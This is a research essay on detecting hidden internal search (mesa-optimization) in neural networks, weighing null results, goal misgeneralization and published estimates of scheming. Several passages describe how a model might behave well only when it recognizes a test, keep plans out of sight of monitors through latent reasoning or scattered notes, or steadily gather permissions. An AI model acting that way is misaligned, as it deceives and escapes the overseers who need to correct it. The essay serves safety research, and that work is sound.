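Their attempt to trace the mechanism would have wrongly ruled out the attention heads if they had tested only one head at a time. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the three heads that drew most strongly on the rhyme word did almost nothing. When they replaced five heads together, the new rhyme appeared 46% of the time. A more precise version of the test raised this to 57%, close to the 63% they got by replacing all the activations at the line break in the most effective layer.

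A probe's errors can also carry over into causal tests that use it. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the Sokoban network's next move by editing its plan, either along directions that a probe had found or directly in the channels that hold the plan. For box movement, the two methods had similar success rates, 82.5% through the probe and 86.3% through the channels. For worker movement, the rates were 20.7% and 53.2%.

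Both rates are low for the worker partly because its channels affect the next move only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included moves when it was. This should have lowered both rates, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The probe apparently found a direction that correlates with the worker's movements but only partly matches the one the network uses. A researcher who had only the probe might have concluded that the plan for the worker hardly mattered.

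### How to make a null result informative

A null result is much more useful if the researchers first show that their method can produce a positive one, usually with a positive control, a case where they know the effect is present. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) describes a strict use of this check. The researchers deliberately altered some networks and tested whether their measurement registered the change. The median effect was 0.205, below the 0.25 they required, so they recorded their main hypothesis as neither supported nor rejected. When they made the alteration stronger in a second stage, the effect rose to 1.447, with a positive result in 11 of 12 cases.

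Liang and Pan's work on CODI has a partial control of this kind, because their methods found the intermediate values on short chains but not on long ones. That supports their null result for arithmetic, but a control for search needs a network that is known to search, and the Sokoban network is the best candidate. For example, before using a method to look for rejected routes in Dualformer, researchers could check that it finds rejected routes in the Sokoban network.

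Researchers could also build networks whose algorithm they already know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this: compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights, and training an ordinary network so that it has to follow a chosen algorithm. The constructions in the proofs by Zhu and colleagues and by Ma and Sojoudi could serve the same purpose, since they specify a graph search layer by layer.

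The existing detection rates are for simple programs rather than search. *Weights to Code* (2026) tests a method for turning small, specially designed transformers into readable programs, using tasks such as adding the last two inputs. For each combination of task and design, the method worked on one-layer networks in either all three training runs or none. It worked where the error on the task was close to zero and failed where the error was large, so the failures probably involved networks that had not learned the task, rather than programs that the method missed.

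Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a similar method for more standard transformers "often recovers" a simple program. The method succeeded on networks that could handle longer inputs than those in their training, which are the networks most likely to contain a simple program.

Saparov and colleagues provide the closest thing to a detection rate for search itself. They found their set-merging procedure in more than 90% of the puzzles they checked with a trained network and in hardly any with an untrained one, so false alarms seem to be rare. But the first rate doesn't quite measure sensitivity, because nobody knew independently whether the network used this procedure on every puzzle.

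Researchers can also measure how strong a signal has to be before their method detects it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this for a test of whether certain descriptors of a network carried information that conventional measurements missed. The researchers added an artificial signal to the data and reran the whole analysis at each of several increasing strengths. The test reliably detected the signal once it reached 0.710 on their scale, whereas the real descriptors measured 0.092. The null result therefore counts against a signal of 0.710 or more, but the test could have missed one several times stronger than the measured value. According to the paper, this calibration applies only to the kind of signal the researchers injected.

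Every positive control shows only that a method can detect the kind of search it was tested on. A method that finds routes on a Sokoban board might still miss a search through possible proofs in a language model. Compiled programs are also likely to be tidier than anything training produces, so detection rates on them will probably overstate how well the method works on trained models.

A null result is also more useful when researchers predict what several different algorithms would look like. Li and colleagues did this for the cup-tracking task. With 16 moves, a probe could read the correct order for 3 of the 16 positions after three layers if the model handled one move per layer, or for 8 if it combined neighbouring moves. Failing to find one pattern is then stronger evidence against the corresponding algorithm, because the researchers found a different pattern that accounts for the behaviour.

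Behavioural tests can give researchers reason to doubt a null result. If a network solves more puzzles when it has extra time, as the Sokoban network does, and also finds its way to a goal that researchers have moved somewhere unfamiliar, it is probably doing something like planning. If probes find nothing in such a network, they have probably missed it. Researchers can't give extra time to a model like Dualformer when it has to choose a step in one forward pass, so they would have to rely more on changing the goal. Neither test is decisive, because a good heuristic can cope with a new goal and extra steps can improve a calculation that involves no search.

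### Can "the tools missed it" excuse any null result?

Someone convinced that models search internally could blame the tools for every failed probe. If no result could count against the claim, it would predict nothing and we would learn nothing from null results. This objection is fair when the claim is only that some kind of search exists somewhere in the network. It is weaker against a specific claim, such as that Dualformer represents the costs of squares it rejected, because a method with a known detection rate could show that claim to be wrong.

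When a network does something that no known mechanism explains, we have reason to suspect the tools. Csordás and colleagues had good reason to keep looking, because their smallest networks reproduced symbols that nobody could find in the activations. A good explanation of how a network gets its answers would remove most of the reason to suspect the tools, so it is stronger evidence against a hidden search than any number of failed probes.

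Cohen and colleagues came close to such an explanation for shortest paths. They wrote the method they had inferred as a program with no neural network, and it solved 99.32% of the test problems, compared with 99.42% for the transformer. Their account also implied that the network's activations needed more dimensions than the graph had links, and a graph of ten points can have up to 45 links. Networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 failed. It did learn when the researchers limited the graphs to 25 links, but not when they allowed 35. These results leave little for a hidden search to explain, although the case would be stronger if the program also made the same mistakes as the network.

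Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic also leaves little room for an undetected search, since the parts they identified produced nearly all of the model's performance. Nobody has explained how language models trained on written steps answer the ProsQA puzzles directly, so an undetected search is still possible there. There is no null result for Dualformer yet, so there is no need to suggest that the tools missed a search.

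The excuse that the tools missed a search would be hard to defend for a particular network if researchers found none using tools that reliably find planted searches in similar networks, and could predict the network's mistakes from a set of heuristics. It would lose credibility more generally if better tools kept finding heuristics wherever earlier tools had found nothing. The evidence so far is mixed. Closer study of the Sokoban network found a search that its researchers had doubted, but in Coconut it found shortcuts where the developers had reported a breadth-first search.

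A blind test could measure both kinds of error. One team would prepare a set of networks, some with a planted search and others with heuristics that give nearly the same answers. Another team would try to tell them apart without knowing how many of each there were. The share of planted searches they found would be their methods' sensitivity to that kind of search, and the share of heuristic networks they mislabelled would be the false-alarm rate. The hard part would be planting a search as untidy as one that training might produce.

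## If a network uses only heuristics, does the concern go away?

If researchers had tools that reliably found planted searches, and those tools found only heuristics in a capable model, that would be good evidence that the model is not a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. Whether the model would also be safer depends on why search seemed dangerous.

### Why the 2019 paper tied risk to search

Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that stay competent in new situations but aim at the wrong thing. A network that searches can work out a good action for a situation it has never encountered, while a network of fixed rules needs more training to change its rules. The searching network computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so its behaviour should keep serving that objective when its surroundings change. For example, if it had learned to reach green arrows instead of maze exits, it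 would navigate skilfully to an arrow wherever someone put it.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe their ultimate worry as "optimization in the direction of some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search gives a network enough structure to have a coherent objective. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A network without search might therefore still be dangerous, and a network that searches might not pursue any coherent objective, much as Leela can find a winning move and then play a cautious one instead.

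Hubinger defended the definition on practical grounds on AXRP. A searcher and a bundle of heuristics can behave identically in training, so which one emerges depends on the training process's inductive biases, such as a preference for simple programs. A definition based on internal structure therefore lets researchers ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. This is a good reason to study search, but it doesn't show that search is the only dangerous structure. Inductive biases could also favour a simple heuristic that goes wrong in new situations.

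### Search and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects to reserving the word "optimization" for selection, which generates options and evaluates them. Control also steers towards a result, but without comparing options. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by turning on the heating whenever the temperature drops.

Demski applies the distinction to trained networks in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any network that steers effectively towards an objective, whether through search, simple feedback or memorized strategies. Demski argues that if a searcher and a non-searching controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same.

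Demski also doubts that anyone can clearly separate search from other methods. Methods such as calculus fall between trying every option and looking up a stored answer, because they use the structure of a problem to find the solution directly. To make x(10 − x) as large as possible, a brute-force search over whole numbers tries each one from 0 to 10 and keeps 5. With calculus, we set the slope, 10 − 2x, to zero and get 5 without comparing options. If the expression changes to x(12 − x), the same method gives 6, while a stored answer of 5 is now wrong. A network that worked like this might not count as a searcher, but it could pursue a new objective as flexibly as one.

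Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" would cover any highly competent policy. Demski agreed that the term needed narrowing and proposed excluding completely short-sighted systems, such as one that answers each question well without steering the world in any direction. But Demski did not settle on a definition of short-sightedness.

Demski also discusses a more serious objection, that there is little reason to expect a network without an explicit goal to be systematically misaligned. One of its heuristics might fail in a new environment, but nothing would make the others fail in the same direction. If a network computed all its actions from one explicit goal, an error in that goal would affect all of them. Demski doesn't think this objection is enough to dismiss mesa-control, but allows that an explicit goal may turn out to be a more useful criterion than search.

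*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training disfavours search because search takes up computation and memory that a network could use for a better policy. But it limits this conclusion to search, and accepts that training might still select for control or goal-directed behaviour.

### Does the search definition fit trained networks?

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett points out that the definition seems to exclude humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Barnett thinks people usually consider at most three or four alternatives and rely mostly on heuristics, and sees little reason to think the brain compares the alternatives against an explicit objective. Yet people can be dangerous. In the comments, Rohin Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would fit the definition, but still expected them to have the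 underlying problem of keeping their capabilities while pursuing the wrong objective.

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, was willing to give up the claim that such systems are optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to select it. The second claim preserves most of the safety concern and doesn't depend on finding search inside the network.

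*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper search and relies on heuristics, many of which came from longer searches. The post predicts that networks will combine heuristics with fragments of search in the same messy way, and that even networks trained on mazes won't solve them by applying one procedure repeatedly. The prediction about mazes looks too strong, since every layer of Saparov and colleagues' graph network merges sets of reachable points, and the Sokoban network extends its paths with the same kernels on every pass.

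### A lander that heads for red ground

Barnett gives an example of a policy with no search at all in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A simulated lunar lander earns a reward for landing on a pad between two flags. The pad is always red during training, so the lander could learn these rules:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
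| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The lander's three rules contain no objective, prediction or comparison between plans. Yet if the real pad is now blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander guides itself competently into the crater. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for an unintended goal. Three rules are enough to cause this because they refer to something the lander can see, so it keeps correcting its course toward the red ground wherever that is.

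A planner whose goal was to reach red ground would also land in the crater, but it would behave differently from the rules in situations they don't cover. If a ridge blocked the direct route, the rules would steer the lander into it, while a planner that could predict the collision would go around. With no red ground in view, the rules give no instruction, but a planner could climb to look for some. And if a planner could predict that engineers would retrain any lander that missed the pad, it could land correctly during tests and look for red ground afterwards. These three rules can't produce that kind of deception.

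*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated similar failures in trained networks. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the networks generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and they didn't need to know whether the networks searched to do this.

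The researchers also tested a maze game that Barnett had proposed, in which a network earns a reward for opening chests and uses up one key for each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so it was always worth picking up another key. When they reversed the ratio, the network usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Barnett suggests that a simple rule could explain this behaviour: follow the wall until a key is in sight, then go to it.

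Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. Their test is whether a network's moves look more like the pursuit of some reward than like a fixed policy with no goal. Both a network of heuristics and a planner can meet this test, and Langosco and colleagues did not establish which of the two they had trained.

Heuristics don't always carry over to new situations well enough for an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree, a readable series of simple tests that leads to an action, to cross a small grid with lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. When the goal or the lava was moved, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but under Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a loss of capability.

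The ambiguity behind these failures comes from the training environment, whether or not the network uses search. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. If its training labels are always right, it could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two policies differ only on code designed to fool the engineer. The paper proves more generally that training may lead to goal misgeneralization whenever the environment leaves the intended goal ambiguous.

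The unintended goal can also be trivial. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studied language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. The models learned to favour a position on the page. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this, though unevenly.

### Can heuristics produce consistent goals?

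If heuristics failed in unrelated ways, they would rarely add up to a coherent goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how consistent small networks are. They trained 108 networks to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and later trained some of them on a second target. They then had each network choose between two objects, using 276 pairs that included unfamiliar colours and shapes.

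To test for consistency, they gave every object a score for each network. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a difference of 1 it is 73%. If a network's choices were inconsistent, no set of scores would predict them well. The scores correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out when calculating them, although nothing in the training had required consistent choices. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

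Brown and Young did not look for search inside the networks. But a network could produce this pattern by giving points for shape and colour and heading for the object with the higher total. For example, if a cross is worth two points and red is worth one, the network will go to a blue cross rather than a red ring in every maze. This is some evidence against the idea that consistent preferences require search, but choosing between objects in a maze is a narrow test. The objection Demski discusses is strongest for a system that handles many kinds of task, where separate heuristics would have to push towards the same unintended result.

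### How dangerous could a network of heuristics become?

Barnett argued that simple outer rules could control very capable parts, such as a theorem prover and a part that finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these parts could run searches of their own. Hubinger considered this a form of optimization in which the rules set the objective. He replied that a system still seemed to need optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, but he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

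Barnett's example shows that the fault need not be in the search. A bad rule might choose Paris as the destination, and the route-finder might then correctly find the fastest way there. The example doesn't show that heuristics alone could be so capable, because the most powerful parts of the system it describes may use search.

*Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* argues that the danger comes from a system's ability to bring about outcomes despite interference, whatever method it uses. One of its examples is AlphaGo's move-choosing network, which steers games of Go towards a win even without its usual tree search. According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, the later AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 without tree search, higher than those of the best human players. So a forward pass can support superhuman performance, at least in a fixed game with an enormous amount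 of training. It is uncertain whether the forward pass uses only heuristics, as the research on Leela shows.

Search could matter more where training provides no guidance. A system that searches can invent a plan it has never tried and predict whether it would work, while a system without search needs some other way to recognize a worthwhile plan. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* suggests that a language model might learn deceptive strategies from examples in its training data. It also suggests heuristics may be more likely to lose their capabilities in a new environment just when their objective fails. A network of heuristics would then be safer than a planner in some unfamiliar situations, because it would fail through incompetence.

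Some kinds of search are more worrying than others. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) are most concerned about general-purpose search, which can take on many different problems and break each into smaller ones. Such a search would need to accept its target as an input. The Sokoban network finds routes for boxes and has no known way to accept another kind of target, so its search alone gives little reason for alarm.

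Heuristics may also make a network's goal harder to identify. If a network used search, researchers might find a distinct part that evaluates outcomes and read the objective from it. With a large set of heuristics, they might be able to work out the effective goal only by studying many parts of the network together with its environment. A safety method that looks for an explicit objective would then find nothing, even if the network consistently steered towards a bad result.

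### Search in written reasoning

A network with shallow internal computation can still search at length if it writes down its reasoning. In the maze with three corridors, a model could write down where each corridor leads and how long it is, then only have to compare two numbers in its last step. Together, the model and its text generate, compare and select plans, though no single forward pass has to carry out the whole search. If the text counts as part of the system, the system meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer.

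This search is not hidden in the first sense, because the rejected options appear in the text. A monitor could see which options the model considered and often which criterion it used. But this works only if the text drives the choice, and it may not. Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks on swapped traces, and those networks solved mazes while writing about different ones.

In a comment on Barnett's post about the term "mesa optimizer", Steven Byrnes explains why even occasional planning matters, using the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks constantly about escape. Carol never plans one, but would walk out through an open door. Bob behaves like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends half an hour gathering information and another half hour planning his escape. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If they fail independently, the chance that Carol finds all five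 open is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But Bob can look for a way to make all five fail together, so he is nearly as great a risk as Alice.

A model could use heuristics for most of its work and write out a search only when a task needs one. An accurate account of its ordinary behaviour might therefore miss the planning that matters most for safety.

### Does shallow computation limit secret plans?

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* regards long-term planning as the part of mesa-optimization that most increases the chance of a catastrophe. If a model can't plan far ahead without writing, it should have to write out its longest plans, where a monitor could find them.

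An ordinary transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, which supports this argument. Later passes can use activations saved from earlier ones, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits of information. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text repeatedly, though the text may not reveal the steps.

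A system can still reach a distant result by repeating short steps. The red-seeking lander never represents its whole flight, but its rules can guide it over any distance. Similarly, a software agent with a habit of accepting every extra permission could gain broad access over a thousand tasks without planning to, and a check that looks for plans could miss this. But the habit would not lead the agent to give up a permission now to gain a more useful one later, unless training had also taught it when that trade is worthwhile.

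*Clarifying mesa-optimization* treats a language model that can write notes to a scratchpad or database, and use them in later actions, as a more capable planner than one that only thinks step by step. People can inspect the notes, but someone has to read them and understand how they fit together. A plan divided among many files could be easy to overlook even if every file were in plain English.

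A model may also have learned a strategy during training, so it doesn't need to work out a long plan when it acts. Working out that it should behave well during tests might take many steps, but recognizing a test and applying a learned rule takes very few. A limit on internal planning therefore makes it harder for a model to devise a new deception in secret, but does much less to stop it from using one it already knows.

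The cap depends on the architecture. Latent reasoning models and looped transformers can form a long plan without writing out any text that a monitor could read.

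## How far should these results move the estimate?

"Hidden mesa-optimization" covers claims of very different strength, and a result that nearly settles one may hardly affect another. There are three hypotheses to separate:

- Some trained networks search internally.
- Today's leading models run short internal searches.
- Today's leading models run long, undetected searches for objectives of their own.

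One clear case would establish that some networks search, and the Sokoban network comes close to being one. A sceptic can still argue that a race between paths doesn't count as search, but failing to find search in another network is irrelevant to that argument.

Evidence on whether leading models run short searches has to come from those models or similar ones. GPT-5.4 planned seven steps ahead on star graphs, and GPT-6 Astra solves hard competition problems without writing out its working, so such models probably have the capacity for a short search. Nobody has shown that they use that capacity to compare alternatives.

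The hypothesis about long searches matters most for safety, but it also requires the most to be true. The search must be long, have escaped detection, and serve an objective that the developers did not intend. If each condition had an even chance of holding once the previous ones did, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight. Experiments that remove search traces test only whether a search survives. They reveal little about objectives because their tasks have fixed right answers. Experiments such as CoinRun, where researchers moved the coin to test which objective the network had learned, are more relevant to the third condition.

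In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had little confidence that any leading model writes out all of its reasoning. But it expected that if Mythos Preview doesn't legibly discuss a topic, any sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic has to fit into a single forward pass. One reason is that the model did no worse on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning, so the exact wording held no hidden useful information. This expectation rests on tests of what the model can do, not on studies of removed traces. It also leaves open how much reasoning fits into one pass, and Astra's later results suggest that the amount is growing.

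### An illustrative calculation

Under Bayes' rule, a result changes the probability of a hypothesis according to how much more likely that result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the model searches, divided by its chance if the model does not. For a null result, this is (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate), where the false-positive rate is the chance that the method detects search when there is none.

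The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model runs a short internal search, examines it using a method with a 5% false-positive rate, and finds nothing. The table gives the new estimate for a sensitive method and an insensitive one.

| Step | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the result | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429 | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429 |
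| Chance of a null result if the model searches | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a null result if it does not | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105 | 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.737 |
| Odds after the result | 0.429 × 0.105 = 0.045 | 0.429 × 0.737 = 0.316 |
| New estimate | 0.045 / 1.045 = 4% | 0.316 / 1.316 = 24% |

The sensitive method would probably have found a search if there were one, so its failure to find one cuts the estimate from 30% to about 4%. The insensitive method misses most searches, so a null result was likely whether or not there was a search, and the estimate falls only to about 24%.

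A positive result, by contrast, would raise the estimate from 30% to 72% even with the insensitive method, because that method is six times as likely to find something in a model that searches (30%) as in one that doesn't (5%). If the false-positive rate were 20% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise only to 39%. Aswal and colleagues' control network suggests that false positives may be common for some methods.

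### From small models to large ones

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher examined the model in question, but researchers usually examine a small network and want to know about a large one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the two are alike, in the sense that either both search or neither does. Otherwise, the result for the small model is unrelated to the large one, and the estimate for the large model stays at 30%. The new estimate is a weighted average of these two cases:

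- With 90% sensitivity: 0.3 × 4.3% + 0.7 × 30% = 22%.
- With 30% sensitivity: 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 30% = 28%.

(This assumes that an unrelated small model would also have a 30% chance of searching. A null result is then equally likely whether or not the models are alike, so it doesn't change the weights.)

The main uncertainty is now whether the small models resemble the large ones. Even a method that never missed a search would leave the estimate at 0.7 × 30% = 21%. If the chance that the models are alike rose from 30% to 80%, the method with 90% sensitivity would bring the estimate down to about 9%. Researchers may therefore learn more about large models by studying larger networks, or by showing that small ones work the same way, than by perfecting a probe on small ones.

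The result also does little to settle disagreements. Someone who started at 60% would end at 58% after the same null result from the insensitive method, so the two people would remain 30 percentage points apart.

The star-graph experiments give some evidence that small and large models are alike and some that they differ. Xu and colleagues saw the large language models they fine-tuned learn in the same two stages as their small transformer, which is a reason to think that lessons about what training can discover carry over from small models to large ones. However, when the models failed on deeper puzzles, a smaller share of the more capable models' errors fell along the correct branch. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn several strategies at once, while smaller ones stick to one. If so, we could infer less about a large network from ruling out one strategy in a small one.

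### Null results that share a blind spot

If five null results came from independent methods, each with 30% sensitivity, we would multiply the odds by 0.737 five times. The estimate for the model itself would fall from 30% to 8.5%.

But suppose all five results came from probes that read weighted sums of the activations, and the network stored its search in a form no weighted sum can read. The probes would all fail for the same reason. If they always succeed or fail together, the five results count as one, and the estimate stays at 24%. In most real cases, the results are partly dependent. Repeating a probe on networks with different random starting points guards against an unlucky training run, but not against a mistaken idea of what a search looks like.

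Liang and Pan reduced this problem by using four methods on their arithmetic networks, which did not all fail in the same cases. On longer chains, where the logit lens and the probes lost the early intermediate values, activation patching still had an effect. When the researchers corrupted an earlier input and copied in activations from the original run at certain latent steps, the network recovered some of the right answers. This usually worked better for later inputs than for earlier ones. Some information about the earlier inputs was therefore still passing through the latent steps, although the network did not hold the values the probes were built to read. This fits better with the network compressing the calculation than with it skipping the calculation.

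All four methods examined the same kind of small network. If that network is unlike a leading model, all four results are weaker evidence about the leading model. In the illustrative calculation, however many methods were used, the estimate for the large model could not fall below 21%.

### Collapse under pressure to shorten

Studies of trace removal are also limited because removing the text leaves the network so few forward passes that a long search would probably fail, whether or not training usually favours heuristics.

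Suppose, again only for illustration, that a taught search would collapse 95% of the time if training generally favors heuristics, and 85% of the time if training doesn't but one forward pass is too short for the whole search. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. After seeing a collapse, someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would raise their probability for the first from 50% to 53%.

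Xu and colleagues say that methods for internalizing written steps are not representative of how developers train leading models, which is mostly by rewarding text prediction or written reasoning. They add that these methods require knowing something about the computation in advance, such as where the hidden steps should go or how many there should be. Ordinary training doesn't supply this information or force a model to compress a written search into its activations.

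Ordinary training doesn't push a model to work without written reasoning, so an internal search that arose there could depend on that writing and fail when it is removed. But a model that can write as much as it likes also has less need to search internally. A collapse when the trace is removed therefore doesn't show which way the estimate for a leading model should move. These experiments would become more relevant if developers began to penalize long reasoning heavily or to train their main models to reason in activations.

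### What each reading predicts

A single null result rarely shows which of the two readings of these findings is right. Comparing results under different conditions can show this more clearly, because the readings often predict different outcomes. In the table, "missed search" means that researchers failed to find search because the models were too small or the tools too weak.

| What changes | If training favours heuristics | If researchers missed search | Verdict so far |
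|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper tasks | Accuracy drops when shortcuts stop working | Accuracy holds until the network runs out of layers | Depends on the training data |
| Larger models | More facts and shortcuts, but little more look-ahead | Longer look-ahead, and eventually comparison of plans | Longer look-ahead, search unproven |
| Extra serial computation | Little benefit | More hard problems solved | Favours search in the Sokoban network |
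| Better tools | Heuristics explain more of the behaviour | Searches turn up where earlier tools found none | Split |
| Changed goals | Old habits continue | The network makes new plans | Barely tested |

Liang and Pan's networks and Xu and colleagues' small transformer failed on deeper tasks, as the heuristics reading predicts. But Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network looked 20 steps ahead after training on puzzles of every depth up to 20. Neither reading explains both results by itself, because success depends heavily on whether training includes easier puzzles that lead up to the hard ones.

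Larger models look further ahead on star graphs and when choosing between "a" and "an", which slightly favours the missed-search reading. But the increase on star graphs is modest, and researchers did not show on either task that the models compare plans. The mathematics Astra does without writing it out is a much larger advance, but part of it may be recall.

Extra computation helped the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, but made almost no difference to Coconut on logic puzzles. A benefit from extra steps is evidence of search only when the task requires a choice.

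Better tools have moved opinion towards search in the Sokoban network and away from it in Coconut. The most useful comparisons re-examine the same network with a better method, because they show whether an earlier failure to find search came from weak tools or from the model being too small. When search is found only in a larger network, both explanations remain possible.

The results of changing the goal are hard to interpret. The CoinRun networks ignored the moved coin, but so would a planner that had learned to aim for the end of the level. Researchers need to change what the network is aiming at. This may be possible in the Sokoban network, where Taufeeque and colleagues identified eight channels that mark the positions of targets, boxes or the worker. Researchers could move a target in these channels without changing the picture of the board, then see whether the plan changes to match.

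### Published estimates

No published estimate gives the probability that leading models run a hidden internal search. The closest estimates are for scheming, where a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. They are most relevant to the hypothesis that models run long internal searches to pursue their own objectives. They don't measure it, because a model could plan such a strategy in its written reasoning without a long internal search, and it could run an internal search without scheming.

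*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training and is somewhat more capable than a human. The estimate assumes standard training, first on text and then with human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals would give a model a motive to scheme, whereas only fairly specific goals would lead it to perform well without scheming.

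Speed is one of the main considerations on the other side, since a schemer has to do reasoning that a straightforward model can skip. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a network has 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of them. In the star-graph results, no fine-tuned model learned to perform more than five coordinated steps in one forward pass, so ten might be a serious burden for a model that can't write out its reasoning. But a step on a star graph may not be comparable to a step in reasoning about one's own training, and a model that writes out its reasoning has plenty of room for ten steps. Carlsmith's estimate came before most of the trace-removal studies and isn't based on them.

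In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They argue that counting possible goals is a bad guide to what training produces. If it were a good guide, almost every network that fits its training examples should fail on new ones, because far more functions fail than succeed. They cite an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from only 992 examples and generalized. Some commenters replied that a proper counting argument gives more weight to simpler goals, and that this version correctly predicts that networks generalize.

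Part of the essay resembles the heuristics reading. Belrose and Pope argue that it is inefficient for a network to keep its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, because the network then can't specialize in the patterns of one task. They also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle to carry out the chains of conditional reasoning that scheming seems to need. But their case does not depend on networks lacking search. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it generates more and more plans, they expect it to settle on something useless that scores well, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital administrator. On this view, finding an internal search would not be enough to show that a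 model pursues its inner objective coherently.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also puts the likelihood very low. The argument starts from four properties a deceptive model would need, the first being goal-directed behaviour. Informal guesses, by contrast, run above 50% for models trained with more and more reinforcement learning in complex environments. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two accounts of training's built-in preferences separately, because researchers understand those preferences too poorly to rely on one. On one account, the outcome depends heavily on the path training happens to take.

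A post from late 2025, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, reports lowering the estimated probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate is for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, and it allows for measures developers might take against scheming. The main evidence is that DeepSeek's r1 can reason at length and knows a lot about AI training, yet shows no signs of scheming in its written reasoning during ordinary training. The post attributes this to written reasoning staying close to the human text from which the model first learned. It adds that the same weights produce both short answers and long reasoning, so good behaviour in one is likely to carry over to the other.

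This post comes closest to using the evidence about internal computation. It assumes that powerful scheming takes more sequential steps than a forward pass contains, and it calls the results of teaching models to reason in activations "very underwhelming". But that describes how well such models perform, not what researchers found inside them.

These differences are easier to compare as odds. Moving from 25% to 15% roughly halves the odds, from 1:3 to 1:5.7. In the illustrative calculation, a null result from testing the model itself with a method of about 50% sensitivity would have the same effect. Moving from 25% to 0.1% divides the odds by 333. That would take between two and three independent null results from a method with 90% sensitivity, and nobody has shown that any method can detect search that reliably in a leading model.

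Anthropic publishes risk ratings instead of probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

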